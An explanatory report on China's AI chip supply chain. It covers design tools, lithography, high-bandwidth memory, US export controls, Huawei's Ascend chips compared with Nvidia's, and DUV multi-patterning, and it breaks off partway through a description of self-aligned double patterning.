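# China's AI chip industry and its dependence on foreign memory, lithography and design tools

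## What is an AI chip made of, and which inputs does China buy from abroad?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer. China's most important designer is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company whose AI chips are called Ascend. Chinese factories make a growing share of the parts, but the industry still relies on foreign companies, or on stocks and machines bought from them earlier, for high-bandwidth memory, the machines that print circuits and the software engineers use to design them. The United States restricts the sale of much of this to China, and Chinese officials object.

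### From design file to server

Engineers begin developing a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout for every layer of the silicon. A modern AI chip holds tens of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do its computing, and these are too numerous to place and connect by hand. The main EDA suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The software also simulates the design and, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*, checks it against the manufacturing process of the factory that will build it. Designers therefore need tools that support that factory's process.

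The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, and SMIC is its main Chinese counterpart. The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up the circuit layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or deposit material following the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it, and China has never been able to buy one. Chinese foundries use older immersion DUV machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and gives it a label such as "7 nm". The number once described a length on the chip but now loosely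 indicates how densely the transistors are packed.

Workers then cut the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The logic die does the computing. It can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, roughly the area a lithography machine can expose at once, so designers who want more computing power put several dies side by side.

A logic die is of little use on its own, because its arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrives late. That data is stored in DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In a laptop, the DRAM sits some distance from the processor on a circuit board, and relatively few wires connect the two. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Memory companies make HBM by thinning DRAM dies, stacking eight or more of them, and running electrical connections vertically through the stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United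 States dominate the business. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, have also begun to produce HBM.

Advanced packaging connects the logic dies to the HBM stacks by placing them side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slice of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the best-known version, TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate process (CoWoS), and notes that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. "Chip" can mean either a single die or the whole package; from here on, "AI chip" means the package.

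The package then goes into a server, and fast links connect many servers into one system. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's individual chips are weaker, but it connects 384 of them across 16 racks and plans systems of up to 8,192 chips.

The table sets the leading foreign suppliers beside the main Chinese ones.

| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Main Chinese suppliers | What China takes from abroad |
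|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Empyrean | Licences to use the programs |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE | Immersion DUV machines, never EUV |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC | TSMC dies, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC | Stacks bought before the controls of December 2024, and smuggled ones |
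| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET, Tianshui Huatian | Some packaging equipment |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD (US) | Huawei, Cambricon | Nvidia chips, when buyers can get them |

Every row includes a Chinese name, but the Chinese suppliers do not all match their foreign rivals. China is strongest in packaging. MacroPolo, an archived think-tank site on the semiconductor industry, rates its position there as "stronger" and its foundries as short of the cutting edge. Chips sold under a Chinese brand can also contain foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the two South Korean makers, Epoch AI reports.

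The inputs also differ in how soon a cut-off hurts. Each memory stack goes into a single chip, so a buyer that loses access can keep producing only until its stock runs out. A lithography machine keeps printing wafers for years after delivery, as long as someone can repair it. Design software falls in between, because a company may need a new licence key to keep using a program it has already installed.

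### Why one missing part holds up the rest

An AI chip needs its parts in fixed proportions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip takes two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and that its maker obtains 200,000 working dies and 400,000 working stacks in a year. The dies would be enough for 100,000 chips and the stacks for only 50,000. In general,

finished chips = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8).

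The maker therefore finishes 50,000 chips and has 100,000 dies left over. Doubling the foundry's output would only add more unused dies, but another 80,000 memory stacks would yield 10,000 more chips. More stacks would keep raising output until the total supply reached 800,000, when the dies would run out.

The industry tracks yield, the share of dies, stacks or packages that work. If one package in ten fails at the last step, only 45,000 of the 50,000 chips work, and each failed package wastes two good dies and eight good stacks.

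The scarcest input has changed over time, even for companies that can buy from any supplier. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but had no similar group of buyers to outbid for packaging or memory. Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory was the tightest later in 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, with all three big suppliers effectively sold out.

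The same calculation applies to China, which has far less memory. Epoch AI assesses that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part that limits Huawei's production in 2026. A shipment of memory might therefore allow China to make many more AI chips, while a new foundry line may not increase output.

Designers can change the proportions of inputs that a chip needs. Huawei has done so with the Ascend 950, which it makes in two versions around the same logic die. The 950PR appears to use something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower DRAM developed for phones and laptops, and Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. This kind of substitution increases the number of chips but makes some of them worse at jobs that depend on memory.

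### How American export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell certain goods, software or services to certain destinations or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which countries each item can't be exported to without a licence.

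When a chip needs an export licence, China's access to it depends largely on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome is open. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved some AI chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from the first policy to the second. These chips remain on the control list, but Chinese buyers may now be able to obtain them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply for American customers and testing by a third party in the United States.

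Other controls apply to particular buyers rather than particular products. The Entity List names organisations that American officials reasonably believe are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply them with the items specified in their entry, which often include goods that anyone else could buy freely. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, generally decides which organisations to add or remove, under the regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Entity List and a smaller list of military users together held nearly 3,500 parties in September 2025, according to Skadden's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties* (2025).

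Huawei is on the Entity List. CXMT was not on it in September 2025 and could still buy American equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Companies can reorganise to escape controls that apply by name. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and Honor stayed off the list and resumed business with American suppliers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that extends the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

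US export controls depend on the foreign direct product rules to cover TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, which make their products mainly in Asia. These rules apply American export law to an item made abroad if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment and the item is going to a specified country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sorts the rules by what went into the product, what the product is, and who will receive it. In 2020 the bureau widened one rule so that companies anywhere need a licence to make chips for Huawei with American tools.

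US export rules reach far because American tools are used nearly everywhere in chipmaking. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) advised its clients that widely used design software alone can be enough to bring foreign-made chip equipment under the rules. Since December 2024, a machine can also fall under them because it contains a chip that nobody could have made without US technology. In June 2026, the German engineering group Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software that it had shipped to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the goods as subject to US law.

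Some of the most important export restrictions come from countries other than the United States. The Netherlands blocks ASML from exporting its EUV machines to China. *Balancing the Ledger*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that this will keep Chinese foundries from reaching the two- and three-nanometre nodes. The United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with its own, but differences remain.

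Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres outside China, and the newest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this. An operator now needs a licence to provide them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the rated output of roughly 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its parent company has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

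### What the two governments say

Washington's stated reason is military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), officials argued that advanced chips would help China to modernise its forces, to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to run mass surveillance. They cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If that policy works as intended, a sale to a private company may end up serving the army. The explanation for the November 2026 rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is more specific about AI. It lists the development of more effective weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among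 the uses to which an advanced model could lend itself. (The text speaks of "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in US government documents.)

US officials have also said openly that they want to slow China's own chip industry. In a December 2024 statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, spoke of "constraining the PRC's ability to indigenize the most advanced technologies". This aim accounts for the controls on machines, memory and software, because a ban on finished chips would achieve little if China could buy everything it needed to make equivalents at home.

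Beijing rejects the security argument as a pretext. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also called the new rule "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese government's usual phrase for one state applying its laws to business conducted in another. The phrase is hard to dispute as a description of the foreign direct product rules, whatever one thinks of their purpose.

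The charge that American export controls are a pretext is harder to settle. China's leaders set out to build a complete semiconductor industry in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls, so American officials did not invent the policy that they say worries them. But they have also traded controls for commercial favours. In July 2025 they dropped a licence requirement on design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. That exchange makes the software restriction look less like a fixed requirement of national security.

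China has its own export controls on those magnets and on the metals gallium and germanium, which manufacturers elsewhere need. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on the same day as Guo's remarks, the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, and asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation".

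## Who designs AI chips in China, and how do they compare with Nvidia's?

At least nine Chinese companies design AI chips, and American limits on Nvidia's sales have left them much of the home market. Huawei is by far the largest. Its Ascend 950 does about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's B300, but the version with faster memory has half the B300's memory bandwidth. Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking thousands of chips into one machine. Its software is years behind Nvidia's, and leading Chinese developers use domestic chips more for running models than for training them.

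### The designers and their market shares

Huawei designs its AI chips, the servers that hold them and the network between the servers. Cambricon specialises in AI chips. The internet companies Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin. Several smaller firms, including Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren and Moore Threads, design GPUs, the general-purpose parallel processors that Nvidia sells.

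Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI chips in 2025. The breakdown below is from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), which credits the Chinese news site Guancha in its text and the Taipei research firm TrendForce in its table heading.

| Company | AI chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | 2,200,000 | 55.0% |
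| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% |
| AMD (US) | 160,000 | 4.0% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 1.7% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 1.2% |

Huawei shipped about half of the AI chips that did not come from Nvidia or AMD. This count does not list Biren or Moore Threads separately.

Analysts agree that the American share is falling fast, but they disagree about its level. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia at 66% of the Chinese market in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected 8% in 2026. TrendForce, which measures the market for AI servers, forecast in June that the share of all foreign suppliers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would rise from 46% to 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20% to 23%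 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). By August TrendForce was forecasting a Chinese share of 90%.

Nvidia's share of the market in 2025 is 55% in one count and 40% in another, while all foreign suppliers together have 34% in a third. Part of the difference must come from counting servers in one case and chips in another. None of the counts adjusts for how powerful each chip is.

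Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that its share in China was zero. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, though some still arrived unofficially. Huawei has since claimed first place, with Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, saying in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia has so few official sales there.

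Chinese chips are gaining market share, but according to Epoch AI, Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Huawei also can't make enough chips for its existing customers. On 17 September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put its overseas plans aside.

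That shortage gives smaller designers an opening. MetaX says its C600 chip went into mass production in May 2026 on an entirely domestic manufacturing process, and it is developing a successor, the C700. Moore Threads has adapted its computing platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Both reports come from *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A Chinese factory can run its own process on Dutch lithography machines, so a "domestic process" may still depend on foreign equipment.

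Some AI labs are also moving into chip design. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, attributes this to rising demand for running models, tighter controls on Nvidia's chips, and the limits of Huawei's capacity and software. A lab that knows which models it will run can leave out circuits they don't need. But it still has to compete with Huawei for foundry capacity and memory.

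### Huawei's Ascend line

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made its logic dies on a 7 nm-class process that used EUV, according to the reference page *Ascend 910*. The chips that followed are easiest to compare by peak arithmetic rate, memory and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory each second.

Chipmakers state the arithmetic rate in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of calculations a second. The rate depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number uses: 16 in the FP16 format, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second. Developers mostly train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and can often use 4-bit numbers to run a finished model.

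| Chip | FP8 rate (PFLOPS) | FP4 rate (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Production or planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 0.8, at FP16 | none | 128 | 3.2 | Q1 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | Q1 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | Q4 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | Q3 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 2028 |
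| Ascend 980 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 2029 |

The figures for the 910C and the two 950s come from Epoch AI. The 910C joins two older Ascend 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). It has no native FP8 mode, so the table gives the FP16 rate that Epoch AI's production totals imply. The rows from the 960DT onward give Huawei's targets, as listed in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). After the 980, Huawei expects to release a chip in 2030 that stacks one layer of logic on another.

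Huawei announced these targets on 17 September 2026, when rotating chairman David Wang gave the launch dates for the two 960s, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A year earlier, the company had planned a single Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. It has since split the design in two, as it did with the 950, and now plans to launch the DT version three quarters earlier than that and the PR version one quarter earlier.

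Huawei's new targets mainly raise performance at FP4, the precision that matters most for running models. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's FP4 rate is double what Huawei had led people to expect. The old plan for the 970 was 8 PFLOPS at FP4 and 4 at FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The new plan raises the FP4 rate to 14 but lowers the FP8 rate, which matters for training, to 3.6.

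Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that a datasheet has yet to confirm some of the numbers. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned. But a launch date is easier to meet than a volume target, because a company can launch a chip with only a few thousand to sell.

### How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?

Before Huawei announced the new roadmap, Epoch AI compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300. It assumed the 950DT cost $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, though there was no authoritative price for the 950DT.

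| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |

Nvidia's lead in arithmetic comes from larger logic dies with more densely packed transistors, and from differences in clock speed, power and circuit design. Huawei trails by less in memory bandwidth, which depends mainly on the memory stacks and the connections to them.

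The last two rows depend on the assumed prices. The Straits Times reported that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. If that increase applies to a base of $20,000, the chip now costs $32,000. If Nvidia's price is unchanged, the B300 would then offer 5.4 times as much arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT. These comparisons are somewhat theoretical for Chinese buyers, since Nvidia does not sell its best Blackwell chips directly in China.

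Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. At FP8, Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead at FP4 to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moved to its next generation, Rubin.

The September roadmap changes that forecast, though only at FP4. A 17.5-fold lead over the Ascend 950 implies that Rubin delivers about 35 PFLOPS. That would be about nine times the 960DT's 4 PFLOPS and a little over four times the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS. The 960PR would also reach the 970's planned rate five quarters early. At FP8, however, the 960s only match the H100 from 2022. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s is 2.3 times the 960DT's and about nine times the 960PR's.

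The 960PR comes closest to Nvidia in 4-bit arithmetic and is furthest behind in bandwidth, so its suitability depends on the workload.

### Why a chip with slow memory can still be useful

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then produces the reply one token at a time, which is called decode. Each token in the reply depends on the ones before it. In the names of Huawei's chips, PR stands for "prefill" and "recommenders" (the systems that choose what to show users), and DT stands for "decode" and "training".

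To see why the stages suit different chips, suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits. The parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of either 950 chip. Processing one token takes about two calculations per parameter, or about 200 billion in all.

For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, prefill takes 2 quadrillion calculations. At 1 PFLOPS, both versions of the 950 need two seconds. The chip also has to read the parameters from memory, but it can use each one for many tokens per read. Reading them all once takes 0.06 seconds on the 950PR and 0.025 seconds on the 950DT. The arithmetic takes far longer than either, so the 950PR's slower memory hardly affects prefill time.

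During decode, speed is limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. The chip must read all 100 gigabytes again for every new token but do only 200 billion calculations, which take 0.0002 seconds. The 950PR can produce at most 16 tokens a second for this user, and the 950DT at most 40. On both chips, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A B300 would produce 80 tokens a second, twice the 950DT's rate, although its arithmetic is nearly seven times as fast.

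Operators reduce the waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each reading of the parameters serves many replies. But the chip must still read the stored intermediate results for each conversation, called the KV cache, separately, so decode still needs a lot of bandwidth.

An operator with both chips can process prompts on the 950PR, a step called prefill, and then pass the KV cache to a 950DT, which has the scarce HBM and generates the reply. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell is much like the 950PR, with the same FP4 rate and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI suspects that American labs may be using the RTX Pro 6000 for prefill too.

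### Linking many weaker chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread the work over many linked chips. Huawei's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the text of a 2025 keynote speech, presents linking chips as the company's answer to the demand for computing power. SuperPoD is Huawei's name for a group of chips that share its fastest network. Nvidia's counterpart is the NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

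| System | Chips on the fastest network | Sending rate per chip | Status or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | Q4 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Second half of 2026 |

These figures, from Epoch AI, show that Huawei's systems have far more chips than Nvidia's. The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each of its 128 computing cabinets, plus 32 cabinets of network equipment, and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Its 8,192 chips have a combined peak of about 16,400 PFLOPS at FP4. About 1,200 Nvidia B300s, filling 17 racks, would match that.

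The extra hardware takes up space and uses electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* estimates that Huawei needs about ten times Nvidia's floor space, power and cooling for a comparable amount of FP4 arithmetic. A larger system also has more switches, cables and optical parts that can fail. Nvidia had manufacturing trouble even with its 72-chip rack.

The networks differ in type as well as size. In a non-blocking network, every chip can send at its full rate at once without congestion, whichever chips are receiving. Engineers can check for this by dividing the chips in half and having each chip in one half send to a chip in the other. The network's capacity for that traffic is its bisection bandwidth.

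If each of a system's 8,192 chips sends 1 TB/s to chips in the opposite half, each half sends 4,096 TB/s to the other. A non-blocking network can carry all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the links between the halves can carry only a quarter as much. Each chip then gets 0.25 TB/s when all of them send across at once, though it may still reach a nearby chip at full speed.

The Nvidia rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 are both non-blocking. The CloudMatrix uses copper cables within each rack and optical links between racks. Huawei could not extend this design to 8,192 chips, so it built the larger system in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joining eight groups. Cost was one consideration. ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB-Mesh Interconnect for Large AI SuperNodes at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reported that a Huawei engineer at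 the conference described the problem as connecting all the chips without spending more on the network than on the chips themselves.

Huawei calls a SuperPoD "a single logical machine", but its speed depends on which chips are exchanging data. The 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data may arrive more slowly, because messages to distant chips pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, or expensive chips will sit idle until their data arrives.

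Nvidia's customers face a similar problem once data leaves the 72-chip rack, when the rate drops from 0.9 to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Two distant Ascend chips might still communicate faster than two Nvidia chips in different racks, but outsiders can't tell because Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth.

Huawei's design suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An operator can spread the experts over many chips, so that each weak chip holds and runs only a small part of the model. The chips then exchange many very small messages, and the delay in sending each one matters more than the capacity of the link. A SuperPoD could come closer to Nvidia's performance on these models than its individual chips do, but Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real use to say how close.

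Huawei plans to link up to 4,096 of the new 960DTs with optical connections placed close to the chips, for a total of 16,000 PFLOPS at FP4, according to ServerNews. The Atlas 950 delivers roughly the same total with twice as many chips.

### Software: CANN and CUDA

Programmers use an AI chip through several layers of software, which break a model into small operations, assign them to different parts of the chip and schedule the movement of data. Nvidia released its version, CUDA, in 2007, and much of the world's AI software relies on it. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018.

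Software can greatly change a chip's useful output. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested two programs for serving a model on the same Nvidia rack, at the same speed for each user. One produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228. This nearly fivefold difference is almost as large as the gap in peak arithmetic between the B300 and the Ascend 950. Because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's, Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to fall further behind in practice than their specifications suggest.

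Part of the difficulty came from the chips' design. Earlier Ascends used SIMD, in which programmers arrange data into blocks and apply each instruction to a whole block. Nvidia's chips use SIMT, in which programmers write instructions for one small task and the hardware runs many copies at once. SIMD uses silicon efficiently but is harder to program, and it does not fit code written for CUDA. Huawei added SIMT circuits to the 950, though they take up some space on the die.

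CANN Next, a newer version of Huawei's software, imitates Nvidia's CUDA, which is one reason customers find the 950PR more attractive than earlier Ascends, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA*. It adds that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were reportedly planning orders. Huawei has also published the code for many parts of CANN and connected Ascend to PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models.

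Nvidia improved its CUDA software partly by working with the most demanding AI labs, which kept finding its weak points. Huawei could gain in the same way, though this process has only begun. Export controls help Huawei by pushing Chinese labs to use its Ascend chips. Those labs also tend to publish their models, which makes it easier for Huawei's engineers to learn what the next chip should do well.

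### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Training a model demands more of both chips and software than running a finished one. A training run can use thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips exchange results after every step, so one faulty chip or slow link may delay all the others. An operator running a finished model can split the chips into groups that each run a separate copy, so a crash interrupts only the users of that copy.

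The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose low-cost models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, tried to train a model called R2 on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The attempt came before the 950, so it is better evidence about the 910 generation and its software than about the chips Huawei sells now.

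Running models has gone better. Tom's Hardware cites reports from China that the 910C reaches roughly 60% of the H100's performance on this work. The 910C's specified FP16 rate is nearly 80% of the H100's, so if the reports are right, some of its capacity goes unused. xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* mentions reports of DeepSeek running models on the 910C in 2025, but calls them thinly sourced.

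The same split between running and training models appears on a larger scale in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. It and other leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times.

DeepSeek's order shows considerable confidence in Huawei's hardware for running models. It would take up half of the 320,000 or so 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September that Ascend chips should be able to run every AI model, in China and abroad. Huawei's next test in training models is the 960DT, which it designed partly for that purpose and plans to launch in early 2027.

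## How does China make logic dies without the most advanced lithography machines?

Each Ascend 950 needs two logic dies from SMIC. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the dies' finest layers in several passes on immersion DUV machines. The extra passes take time and spoil more dies, which is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies much smaller than the 910C's. SMIC's latest process packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's N6, which is several generations old, and half as tightly as the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips from 2030.

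### What one exposure can print

Light spreads as it passes through a mask and a lens, so lines that are too close together blur into one. Engineers state the limit as a half-pitch, which is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but a film of water between lens and wafer raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask design, the angle of the light and the quality of the coating. The two kinds of machine compare as follows:

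- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = about 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.33 = about 13 nm

One DUV exposure can therefore print lines as close as 80 nm apart, and one EUV exposure can print them as close as 26 nm apart. Better masks and coatings help only a little, because k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that value the DUV half-pitch is still 36 nm, so the lines are about 72 nm apart.

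SMIC's customers need finer lines than a single DUV exposure can print. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured it under an electron microscope. The wires in the lowest layer are 32.5 nm apart. Several layers up, they are 80 to 82 nm apart, which is at the limit of a single DUV exposure.

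### Printing one layer in several passes

Multi-patterning gets around the limit by building one layer from several coarser patterns. In the simplest method, the foundry splits the lines between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, then prints the rest in the gaps. Each exposure prints lines 80 nm apart, so the lines in the finished layer are 40 nm apart.

The weakness of this method is alignment. Suppose the lines and the gaps between them should all be 20 nm wide, and the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side. The gaps then alternate between 16 and 24 nm. Wires separated by a narrow gap are more likely to short-circuit, and they carry signals more slowly.

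Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by using a single exposure to fix the position of every line:

1. A lithography machine prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film, which covers the tops and sides of the ridges.
3. An etching machine removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for each ridge, 40 nm apart.
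5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer underneath.

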